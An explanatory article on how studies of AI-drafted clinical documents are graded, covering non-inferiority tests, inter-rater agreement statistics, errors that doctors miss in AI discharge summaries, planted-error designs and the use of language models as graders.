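Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports more figures from the published paper. The doctors checked summaries from five London sites against the full electronic records. They scored 26.2% of the AI drafts at 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the originals. For the section on requested actions and plans after discharge, the shares were 26.8% for the AI drafts and 51.5% for the originals.

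These figures favour the AI, but they also show the limits of asking whether a doctor would sign off a draft. If 92% of the drafts were approvable and 26.2% scored 3 or higher for potential harm, at least 18% must have been both. A draft can be both because a doctor can fix a dangerous omission with a minor change, such as adding one line about a blood test. But the doctor has to notice the omission, and a doctor on a busy ward who signs the draft unread leaves the danger in place.

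The 70% for the originals is surprising because these were the hospital's real summaries, yet the study's doctors would have held back three in ten for larger changes. The originals may have been poor, as other research on discharge summaries suggests. Doctors may also be stricter in a study, where no patient is waiting to go home. If so, neither percentage predicts how often doctors would sign these texts in practice, although the comparison between them may still hold.

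The Dutch study by Mehri and colleagues asked a similar question, but its graders trusted the originals more often than the AI drafts. They didn't have the patient records, so they could easily see what a short draft left out by comparing it with a longer original, but they couldn't see what the original left out. The London doctors could find the omissions in both. They could also approve a text subject to minor changes, while the Dutch graders had to say whether they would trust it for routine use. The London study also used a prompt that clinicians had helped to write. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, so it is hard to say which result another hospital should expect.

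The London drafts covered 645 stays, and the originals covered 649 different ones. With groups this large, differences between patients alone are unlikely to explain a 22-point gap, provided that nothing systematic decided which stays got which kind of summary. The median stay was only three days, so the result may not apply to records that span years of visits, like those in the pemphigus study.

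### Showing that a draft is no worse

If a draft saves doctors time, a hospital may only need it to be about as good as the original. The London researchers therefore designed their study to test for non-inferiority, that is, whether the new method is worse than the old one by more than a stated amount.

The stated amount is the margin, and the researchers have to fix it before they see the data. They then calculate the difference between the two results with its 95% interval. The draft is non-inferior if

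lower limit of (AI result − original result) > −margin

In the London study, the difference in approval was 22.2 percentage points. A rough interval, calculated from the group sizes as if every judgement were independent, runs from 18 to 26 points. Yesil reports that the drafts met the margin but does not give its size. The whole interval lies above zero, so the drafts would have passed with any margin.

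The choice of non-inferiority margin matters when the results are close. In the UCSF study, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, the originals scored 0.10 points higher than the drafts for overall quality, out of 5 (P = .21). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the drafts from about 0.26 points worse to 0.06 points better. The drafts would be non-inferior with a margin of 0.5 points but not with a margin of 0.2, so someone who chose the margin after seeing these results could reach either conclusion.

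Passing such a test means only that the drafts are close to the originals, so the quality of the originals matters a great deal. If a hospital's doctors would approve 70% of the existing summaries and the margin is 10 points, drafts they would approve 65% of the time could pass in a large enough study.

Careless grading also makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Graders who skim, or who choose at random when unsure, pull the two groups' scores together and push preferences towards 50%. This works against researchers trying to show that the AI is better, so they have more reason to prevent it than researchers running a non-inferiority study. One safeguard is to include a few reports with known serious errors and check that the graders reject them.

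The pemphigus study did not test non-inferiority, but its preference result shows how demanding such a test is. Suppose a hospital would accept the drafts if dermatologists chose them at least 40% of the time. The drafts would just pass using the simple interval of 41% to 65%, but would fail using the interval of 38% to 68%, which allows for the repeated patients. If dermatologists really were evenly split between drafts and originals, a study would need about 200 patients, with one choice per patient, to have an 80% chance of passing.

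## Who grades, how far graders agree and what they miss

A larger sample does not help much if the graders are unreliable. Researchers can check whether graders' scores are consistent and whether they are correct, but most papers report only on consistency, by giving a figure for agreement.

### Three measures of the same marks

Researchers measure agreement with several statistics, and when graders give similar marks, one statistic can show strong agreement while another shows weak agreement. In this invented example, two graders mark two batches of ten reports on a scale of 1 to 5. The mixed batch contains reports of every quality, and the good batch contains almost only excellent ones.

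| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed batch, grader A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed batch, grader B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Good batch, grader A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Good batch, grader B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

In both batches, the graders gave eight reports the same mark and differed by one point on the other two.

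| Measure | Mixed batch | Good batch |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | −0.11 |
| ICC | 0.95 | −0.13 |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Kappa is the agreement left over after allowing for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would match if they handed out their marks at random. In the mixed batch, each grader gave each mark to a fifth of the reports, so chance agreement is 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20. In the good batch, each gave 90% of the reports a 5 and the other 10% a 4, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The graders matched on 80% of the good batch, slightly less than chance, so kappa is negative.

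The ICC divides the variation in the marks into parts:

ICC = V(reports) / (V(reports) + V(graders) + V(rest))

V(reports) is the variation due to real differences between reports, V(graders) is the variation due to differences in graders' strictness, and V(rest) is the remaining variation. In the good batch the reports hardly differ, so the numerator is close to zero. The estimate falls below zero because two marks for the same report are less alike than marks for different reports.

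AC2, which the statistician Kilem Gwet devised, has the same form as kappa with two changes. Graders get partial credit for near misses, here 0.75 for marks one point apart. Chance agreement is also calculated differently. With this kind of credit on a five-point scale, it is

chance agreement = 0.75 × sum of π(1 − π)

where π is the share of all marks that fall on a given point. In the good batch, this gives 0.75 × (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.135, far below kappa's 0.82. With partial credit, observed agreement is 0.95, so AC2 is (0.95 − 0.135) / (1 − 0.135) = 0.94. The idea is that graders who give nearly everything the same mark are probably not guessing.

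Each result is correct for a different purpose. AC2 is high because the graders' scores were never far apart. Kappa and the ICC are low because each grader found one flawed report, but not the same one. Kappa and the ICC are therefore more useful to a hospital that wants graders to pick out bad drafts. Two graders who gave every report a 5 without reading it would also get a perfect AC2 of 1, while kappa and the ICC would be undefined.

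Real marks are often as lopsided as those in the good batch. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, 136 of the 150 correctness marks for the physicians' notes were 5s, 12 were 4s and two were 3s. Graders who marked at random in those proportions would agree 83% of the time. A low kappa, such as the 0.09 for the HistoGPT pathologists, is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the spread of answers.

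Mehri and colleagues measured agreement on their Dutch discharge summaries with AC2 because the scores were skewed. AC2 was 0.87 for the drafts' total scores and 0.85 for the originals', which they take as support for the reliability of their results. Agreement was highest for correctness (0.93 and 0.94). But the graders could check correctness least, since they did not have the patients' records, and two graders who cannot see an error will agree that there isn't one.

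Their yes-or-no question about trust gives a second view of the same graders. The figures below were calculated from the published counts.

| Trust for routine clinical use | Drafts | Originals |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders gave the same answer | 88% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| "No" answers that the other grader shared | 18 of 52 | 0 of 13 |

When one doctor distrusted a draft, the other did too only about a third of the time. That is more than the 9% expected by chance, since 9% of all answers about the drafts were "no". But a hospital that relied on one doctor to catch untrustworthy drafts would get quite a different list from a colleague's.

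### One grader or the average of several

The ICC comes in several forms, which papers do not always distinguish. ICC(2,1) is the reliability of one grader's mark, and ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the average of k graders' marks. Averages are steadier, so the second is always higher when there is any agreement at all. The standard conversion is

ICC for one grader = ICC(2,k) / (k − (k − 1) × ICC(2,k))

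Pradeepkumar, Chen and Sun (2026), in *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild*, built a model that writes reports on EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). Six graders, a mix of clinicians and biomedical engineering researchers, each scored 20 cases. For each case, they saw the clinician's report, labelled as correct, and scored three anonymous AI reports from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. Agreement among the graders, measured by ICC(2,k), was 0.79, which Pradeepkumar and colleagues call good.

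The ICC is good, but it applies to the average of six graders' scores. By the formula, one of these graders alone would have an ICC of about 0.39, and the average of two about 0.56. The paper's other figures also suggest that individual graders agreed less closely. Graders were within one point of each other 74% to 80% of the time, so in at least a fifth of comparisons they were two or more points apart on a five-point scale. Kendall's W, which measures how similarly a group ranks things, was 0.40 to 0.49. For six graders, that implies an average rank correlation between pairs of graders of only 0.28 to 0.39.

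The same conversion gives a worse result for the cardiac surgery study by Gao and colleagues. They describe most of their ICC(2,k) values as moderate, which usually means 0.50 to 0.75, and the lower ends of the 95% intervals fall between 0.25 and 0.34. These values are for averages over 15 surgeons, so one surgeon's ICC would be between 0.06 and 0.17. The estimate is very rough because the study had only ten drafts, but it suggests that a single surgeon's mark carried little information about which draft was better.

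| Study | Published ICC | Graders per report | One grader alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDSQI-9 total score | 0.867 | about 4 | 0.63, if the figure describes an average |
| EEG reports | 0.79 | 6 | 0.39 |
| Cardiac surgery summaries | moderate | 15 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| Pemphigus summaries | 0.648 to 0.723 | 2 evaluations | 0.48 to 0.57, if the figure describes an average |

The last column, calculated for this comparison, makes the pemphigus graders look better than the published figures do. They look better still given how similar their reports were. The PDSQI-9 developers had models write bad summaries on purpose, and the EEG graders compared one good system with two weaker ones. Reports that differ so much are easy to tell apart, which raises the ICC even if the graders are no more careful. The pemphigus drafts all came from one model, and most of their marks were probably between 7 and 9.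 An ICC of about 0.7 on such similar reports is respectable. Ranking studies by ICC without considering how varied their reports were would be a mistake.

### Two people or one person twice

The pemphigus figure is harder to use because it is unclear whether it compares two dermatologists or one dermatologist's two sessions. Yilmaz and colleagues call it inter-rater reliability in their methods and inter-session reliability in their results.

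Most of the details fit together if each dermatologist graded the 30 patients over two sittings, perhaps 15 at a time. According to the methods, each evaluator completed two sessions, and the total of 60 comes from 30 patients times two evaluators; both statements would be true. The ICC would then compare two people, and "session" would be a loose word for one person's set of marks.

If the ICC compares two dermatologists, a hospital can expect a second experienced dermatologist to broadly agree on which drafts were good, with a fair amount of disagreement about individual ones. If it instead compares one dermatologist's two grading sessions, it is more like an upper limit on agreement between dermatologists, who would normally differ in taste and strictness as well as being inconsistent themselves. Even that limit could be too high, because the paper doesn't give the interval between the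 sessions, and a grader who remembers the first mark will tend to repeat it.

If one person did both evaluations, preference for the AI drafts may have risen because the grader came to like them more on second reading, perhaps after getting used to their format. Doctors who used the system every day might do the same.

If two dermatologists had each graded all 30 patients twice, the study could have estimated how well they agreed with each other and how consistent each was with their own earlier grades. It would take less grading to have each of them repeat only ten patients, a few weeks later and in a new order.

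Yilmaz and colleagues checked the model's consistency much more thoroughly than the graders'. They ran the full retrieval test ten times, and the model's accuracy stayed between 82.00% and 82.67%. This stability is useful, but the model could still have repeated the same errors, such as a wrong date, in every run.

### The choice of specialist

Two groups of qualified doctors can each agree among themselves and still reach different conclusions. Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, using 200 CT reports on cancer patients. The impression is the short conclusion at the end of a radiology report, often the part the referring doctor reads first. Each report had three impressions, written by the original radiologist, a custom model trained on the institution's own reports, and a general-purpose language model. Some of the team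 work for Rad AI, which sells software for writing impressions, so they had an interest in the custom model doing well.

Three groups of blinded graders chose the impression they preferred. The shares below were calculated from the published differences between them, assuming graders always chose exactly one impression.

| Graders | Original (41 words) | Custom model (34 words) | General model (75 words) |
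|---|---|---|---|
| 4 radiologists who wrote the originals | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| 3 independent radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| 3 oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

The radiologists who wrote the originals found the general model's impressions almost unacceptable, but the oncologists, who treat the patients, liked them as much as the others. The team would have reported that the general model failed if it had recruited only radiologists, and a three-way tie if it had recruited only oncologists.

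Length explains much of the split. On a scale of 1 to 3, both groups of radiologists gave the general model about 1.3 for conciseness and the other two sources between 2.7 and 2.9. They also rated the general model the most complete. The oncologists, who scored clarity and usefulness instead, found it slightly clearer than the originals (2.92 against 2.79) but no more useful. In half of the 150 optional comments, graders gave the level of detail as their reason.

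The first group had an extra reason to favour the originals, because they had written them and could probably recognise some of their own sentences. The originals led the custom model by nine points in this group, but the lead disappeared among the independent radiologists. Even the nine-point lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so this is only weak evidence that authors favour their own work.

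Agreement within the groups was mostly poor. Phadke and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected statistic, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Among the independent radiologists, alpha was 0.67 for conciseness, 0.30 for completeness and 0.03 for correctness. Among the oncologists, it was −0.09 for clinical usefulness.

Alpha for the choice of impression was 0.03 among the independent radiologists and 0.29 among the oncologists. The radiologists as a group clearly disliked the long impressions, but one radiologist's choice for a given patient hardly helped to predict a colleague's. The oncologists had no overall favourite but tended somewhat to choose the same impression for the same patient, so they probably had real preferences that varied from case to case, despite the draw in the table. Both estimates have wide intervals, so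 the contrast is tentative.

Phadke and colleagues attribute the low agreement to legitimate differences in clinical judgement rather than measurement error. This is plausible for usefulness, but less so for correctness, where a statement either matches the scan or doesn't. A simpler explanation is that nearly all the correctness marks were at the top of a three-point scale, which can make chance-corrected statistics very low even when graders mostly agree. Each grader may also have caught different errors.

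### A radiologist and two residents

*Can AI write reports like a radiologist?* by Zanardo, Albano and colleagues (2026) gives separate scores for each grader. The team mixed 104 radiologist-written reports on MRI scans of the lower back with 21 reports by ChatGPT-4o. A board-certified radiologist with two years of experience and two senior residents scored the reports from 1 to 5 without seeing the scans. The table shows median scores, with the AI reports first.

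| Dimension | Radiologist | Resident 1 | Resident 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging findings | 2 and 3 | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| Conclusions | 2 and 4 | 2 and 5 | 4 and 5 |
| Adherence to guidelines | 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Description of technique | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

All three graders preferred the radiologists' reports, but by very different margins. One resident scored the AI's conclusions three points lower than the radiologists', and the other scored them one point lower. The radiologist was the strictest grader and gave the human reports a median of only 3 for their findings.

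The graders also guessed which reports the AI wrote. Resident 2 identified 14 of the 21 AI reports and never mistook a human report for an AI one. Resident 1 identified only three and wrongly attributed 25 human reports to the AI, but still gave the AI reports much lower marks. Prejudice against recognised AI text therefore can't explain Resident 1's scores, which makes it less likely to be the main explanation for the other graders' scores.

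Other features of the design favoured the radiologists. The team chose the radiologists' reports partly for completeness, whereas ChatGPT wrote from invented scenarios, so the graders were not comparing two reports on the same patient. Zanardo and colleagues found no false statements in the AI reports, but the scores cannot confirm this because the graders could judge accuracy only by a report's coherence and detail.

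A general practitioner and an orthopedic surgeon, the kinds of doctors who receive these reports, scored how easy they were to understand. Both gave the AI reports a median of 3 and the human reports medians of 4 and 5. Unlike the oncologists in the other study, they sided with the radiologists. This difference may come from the texts rather than the readers, because the general-purpose model in the oncology study was summarizing real findings and had a long prompt with more than a dozen instructions on writing impressions.

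### Errors that doctors let through

Graders can agree perfectly and still overlook the same mistakes. To count these, researchers need a list of errors that does not come from the graders. A recent trial at a paediatric emergency department had such a list. The figures here come from *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the trial's medRxiv paper.

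The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have discharge documents that doctors assembled from templates or that an AI model drafted on the hospital's own computers. Doctors reviewed the AI drafts before signing them. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts, and the doctors edited 48 of those drafts.

| Error in the AI drafts | Corrected | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
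| Unsupported addition | 18 of 22 | 82% (61% to 93%) |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 6 of 22 | 27% (13% to 48%) |

The intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the formula assumes that errors are independent, and several may have come from the same draft.

An unsupported addition stands out because the doctor has just seen the child and does not remember it. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it reads like ordinary medical prose. Suppose a note says that a patient has "MS", meaning mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and the draft says "multiple sclerosis". A reader would have to check the note or know the patient to notice the error.

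The 82% figure may overstate how many invented statements the doctors recognised, because a doctor may delete a sentence as unnecessary without noticing that it is false. Correcting a wrong abbreviation requires knowing the right one, so doctors can't do it by accident. Of the 44 known errors, 20 remained in the signed documents.

No discrepancy in the final records for physicians counted as seriously consequential in either group. That is reassuring, but with 58 AI-drafted documents, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The doctors in the trial were signing documents during their shifts. Graders in a study usually have more time but know less about the patient, so they might do better or worse.

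Doctors writing for adult inpatients may have the same difficulty. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), residents edited AI drafts and physicians' originals, and senior physicians then compared the two edited versions. The senior physicians rated them equal in overall quality, but judged the AI-based versions to contain more false statements, by about one point on a ten-point scale. They attributed many of these to awkward language and events in the wrong order. A dermatologist checking a pemphigus draft would have to look for the same kinds of errors.

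How hard graders look may also affect what they find. In Williams and colleagues' study, reviewers checked GPT-4's emergency summaries against the physician's note for specific types of fault. They found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and omissions in 47%. The Dutch graders, who worked without the records, reported no hallucinations. They had also been told to watch for them, but could record them only in a comments box, not as a separate score.

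The models and texts differ, so the true rates may too. But if 5% of the Dutch drafts, about 15, contained an invented statement, and graders without the record noticed one in ten on average, they would have had about a one-in-five chance of finding none.

### Planted errors and the source record

Researchers can measure what graders miss by planting errors in finished reports and counting how many the graders mark. For the pemphigus summaries, useful errors to plant would include a wrong year for the last rituximab dose, a reversed hepatitis test result, an invented infection and a deleted side effect. Each type needs its own detection rate, because the paediatric trial suggests that doctors can be good at catching one type and poor at catching another.

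Detection rates help readers interpret ordinary scores. If graders notice half of the planted date errors, they probably miss about half of the real ones. A pemphigus draft that lost two points for dates should then have lost about four.

Researchers should also plant the same errors in the clinicians' originals, because otherwise they can't tell whether graders miss errors more often in the AI's text. If graders miss the same share in both, the comparison is still roughly fair, although both get higher scores than they deserve. If graders miss more in the AI's text, perhaps because it reads smoothly, the comparison favours the AI.

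Graders who find an obviously planted mistake may become suspicious of every later report, so planted mistakes have to resemble the ones models make. The altered reports also have to be left out of the main results. Measuring a detection rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 planted errors of one type. Reaching 100 wrong dates in the pemphigus study would mean planting more than three in every draft, so a study of that size could give only a rough estimate.

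Two graders who search independently can also be used to estimate how many errors were missed, without planting any. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The graders found 16 different errors between them, so they both missed about four. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish they catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Errors that almost nobody notices, such as plausible wrong abbreviations, break this assumption and make the estimate too low.

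Giving graders the source record should raise detection most for errors that look plausible, because only the record can expose them. Researchers could measure the effect by planting errors in a set of reports, giving half the graders the full record and the other half only the reports, and comparing detection rates and time spent. If the record made little difference, that would suggest that graders don't open it, and a hospital could not count on its doctors to do so either. A less demanding option is to show each statement beside the passage it came from. This helps graders catch inventions and wrong dates but not omissions, since a missing statement has no passage beside it.

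### AI as the grader

Researchers increasingly use language models to score reports because a model can read every record in full without fatigue. Shen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Dermatology MLLMs*, built two such graders for texts that describe a skin image and reason towards a diagnosis. DermBench uses a general language model to compare each text with a reference that dermatologists have approved. DermEval uses no reference. Shen's team trained it to predict the dermatologists' scores from the image and the text.

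DermBench and DermEval both give marks from 0 to 5 on six dimensions, including accuracy and safety. Across 4,500 cases, DermBench's scores differed from the experts' by 0.251 points on average, and DermEval's by 0.117.

The meaning of DermEval's average difference of 0.117 from the experts' scores depends on how varied those scores were. If 24 of 25 texts deserved a 5 and one dangerous text deserved a 2, a grader that gave everything a 5 would be off by only 0.12 on average. In Shen and colleagues' data, dermatologists revised the reference texts until they earned a 5 on every dimension, while the other texts varied in quality. The share of bad texts that DermEval identified would be more useful than the average difference.

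The expert scores are a weak standard too, because they came from two co-authors, both dermatologists, who could see each other's marks and discussed disagreements until they reached one verdict. One was the head of the department and had more than twenty years of experience, while the other had more than four, so the verdicts may lean towards the senior one. Shen and colleagues did not calculate how well the two agreed before their discussions, so it is impossible to say whether DermEval is closer to the experts than a third dermatologist would be.

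Pradeepkumar and colleagues also used an AI grader for their EEG reports, and it picked the same winner as the six human graders. The agreement covering the patients' data prohibited them from using the strongest commercial models, so they used Qwen2.5-72B. It is from the same family as the language model inside their own system, so a bias toward familiar phrasing may have helped that system win.

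AI and human graders do not always agree on whose work is best. In *Divergent Realities* (2025), ten dermatologists and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, wrote treatment plans for five difficult skin cases. The dermatologists scored all the plans without knowing who had written them. On average they preferred their colleagues' plans, and they ranked o3 eleventh of the twelve writers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same plans with the same instructions and ranked o3 first and GPT-4o second, ahead of every dermatologist.

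The dermatologists may have marked down sound advice that differed from their usual practice, or Gemini may have given higher marks to plans written the way a language model writes them. Five cases without patient outcomes are not enough to show which ranking was better. Researchers could at least test both kinds of grader by the same standard if they put a dangerous dose or a forbidden drug combination into some of the plans and compared how often the dermatologists and the AI lowered their marks.
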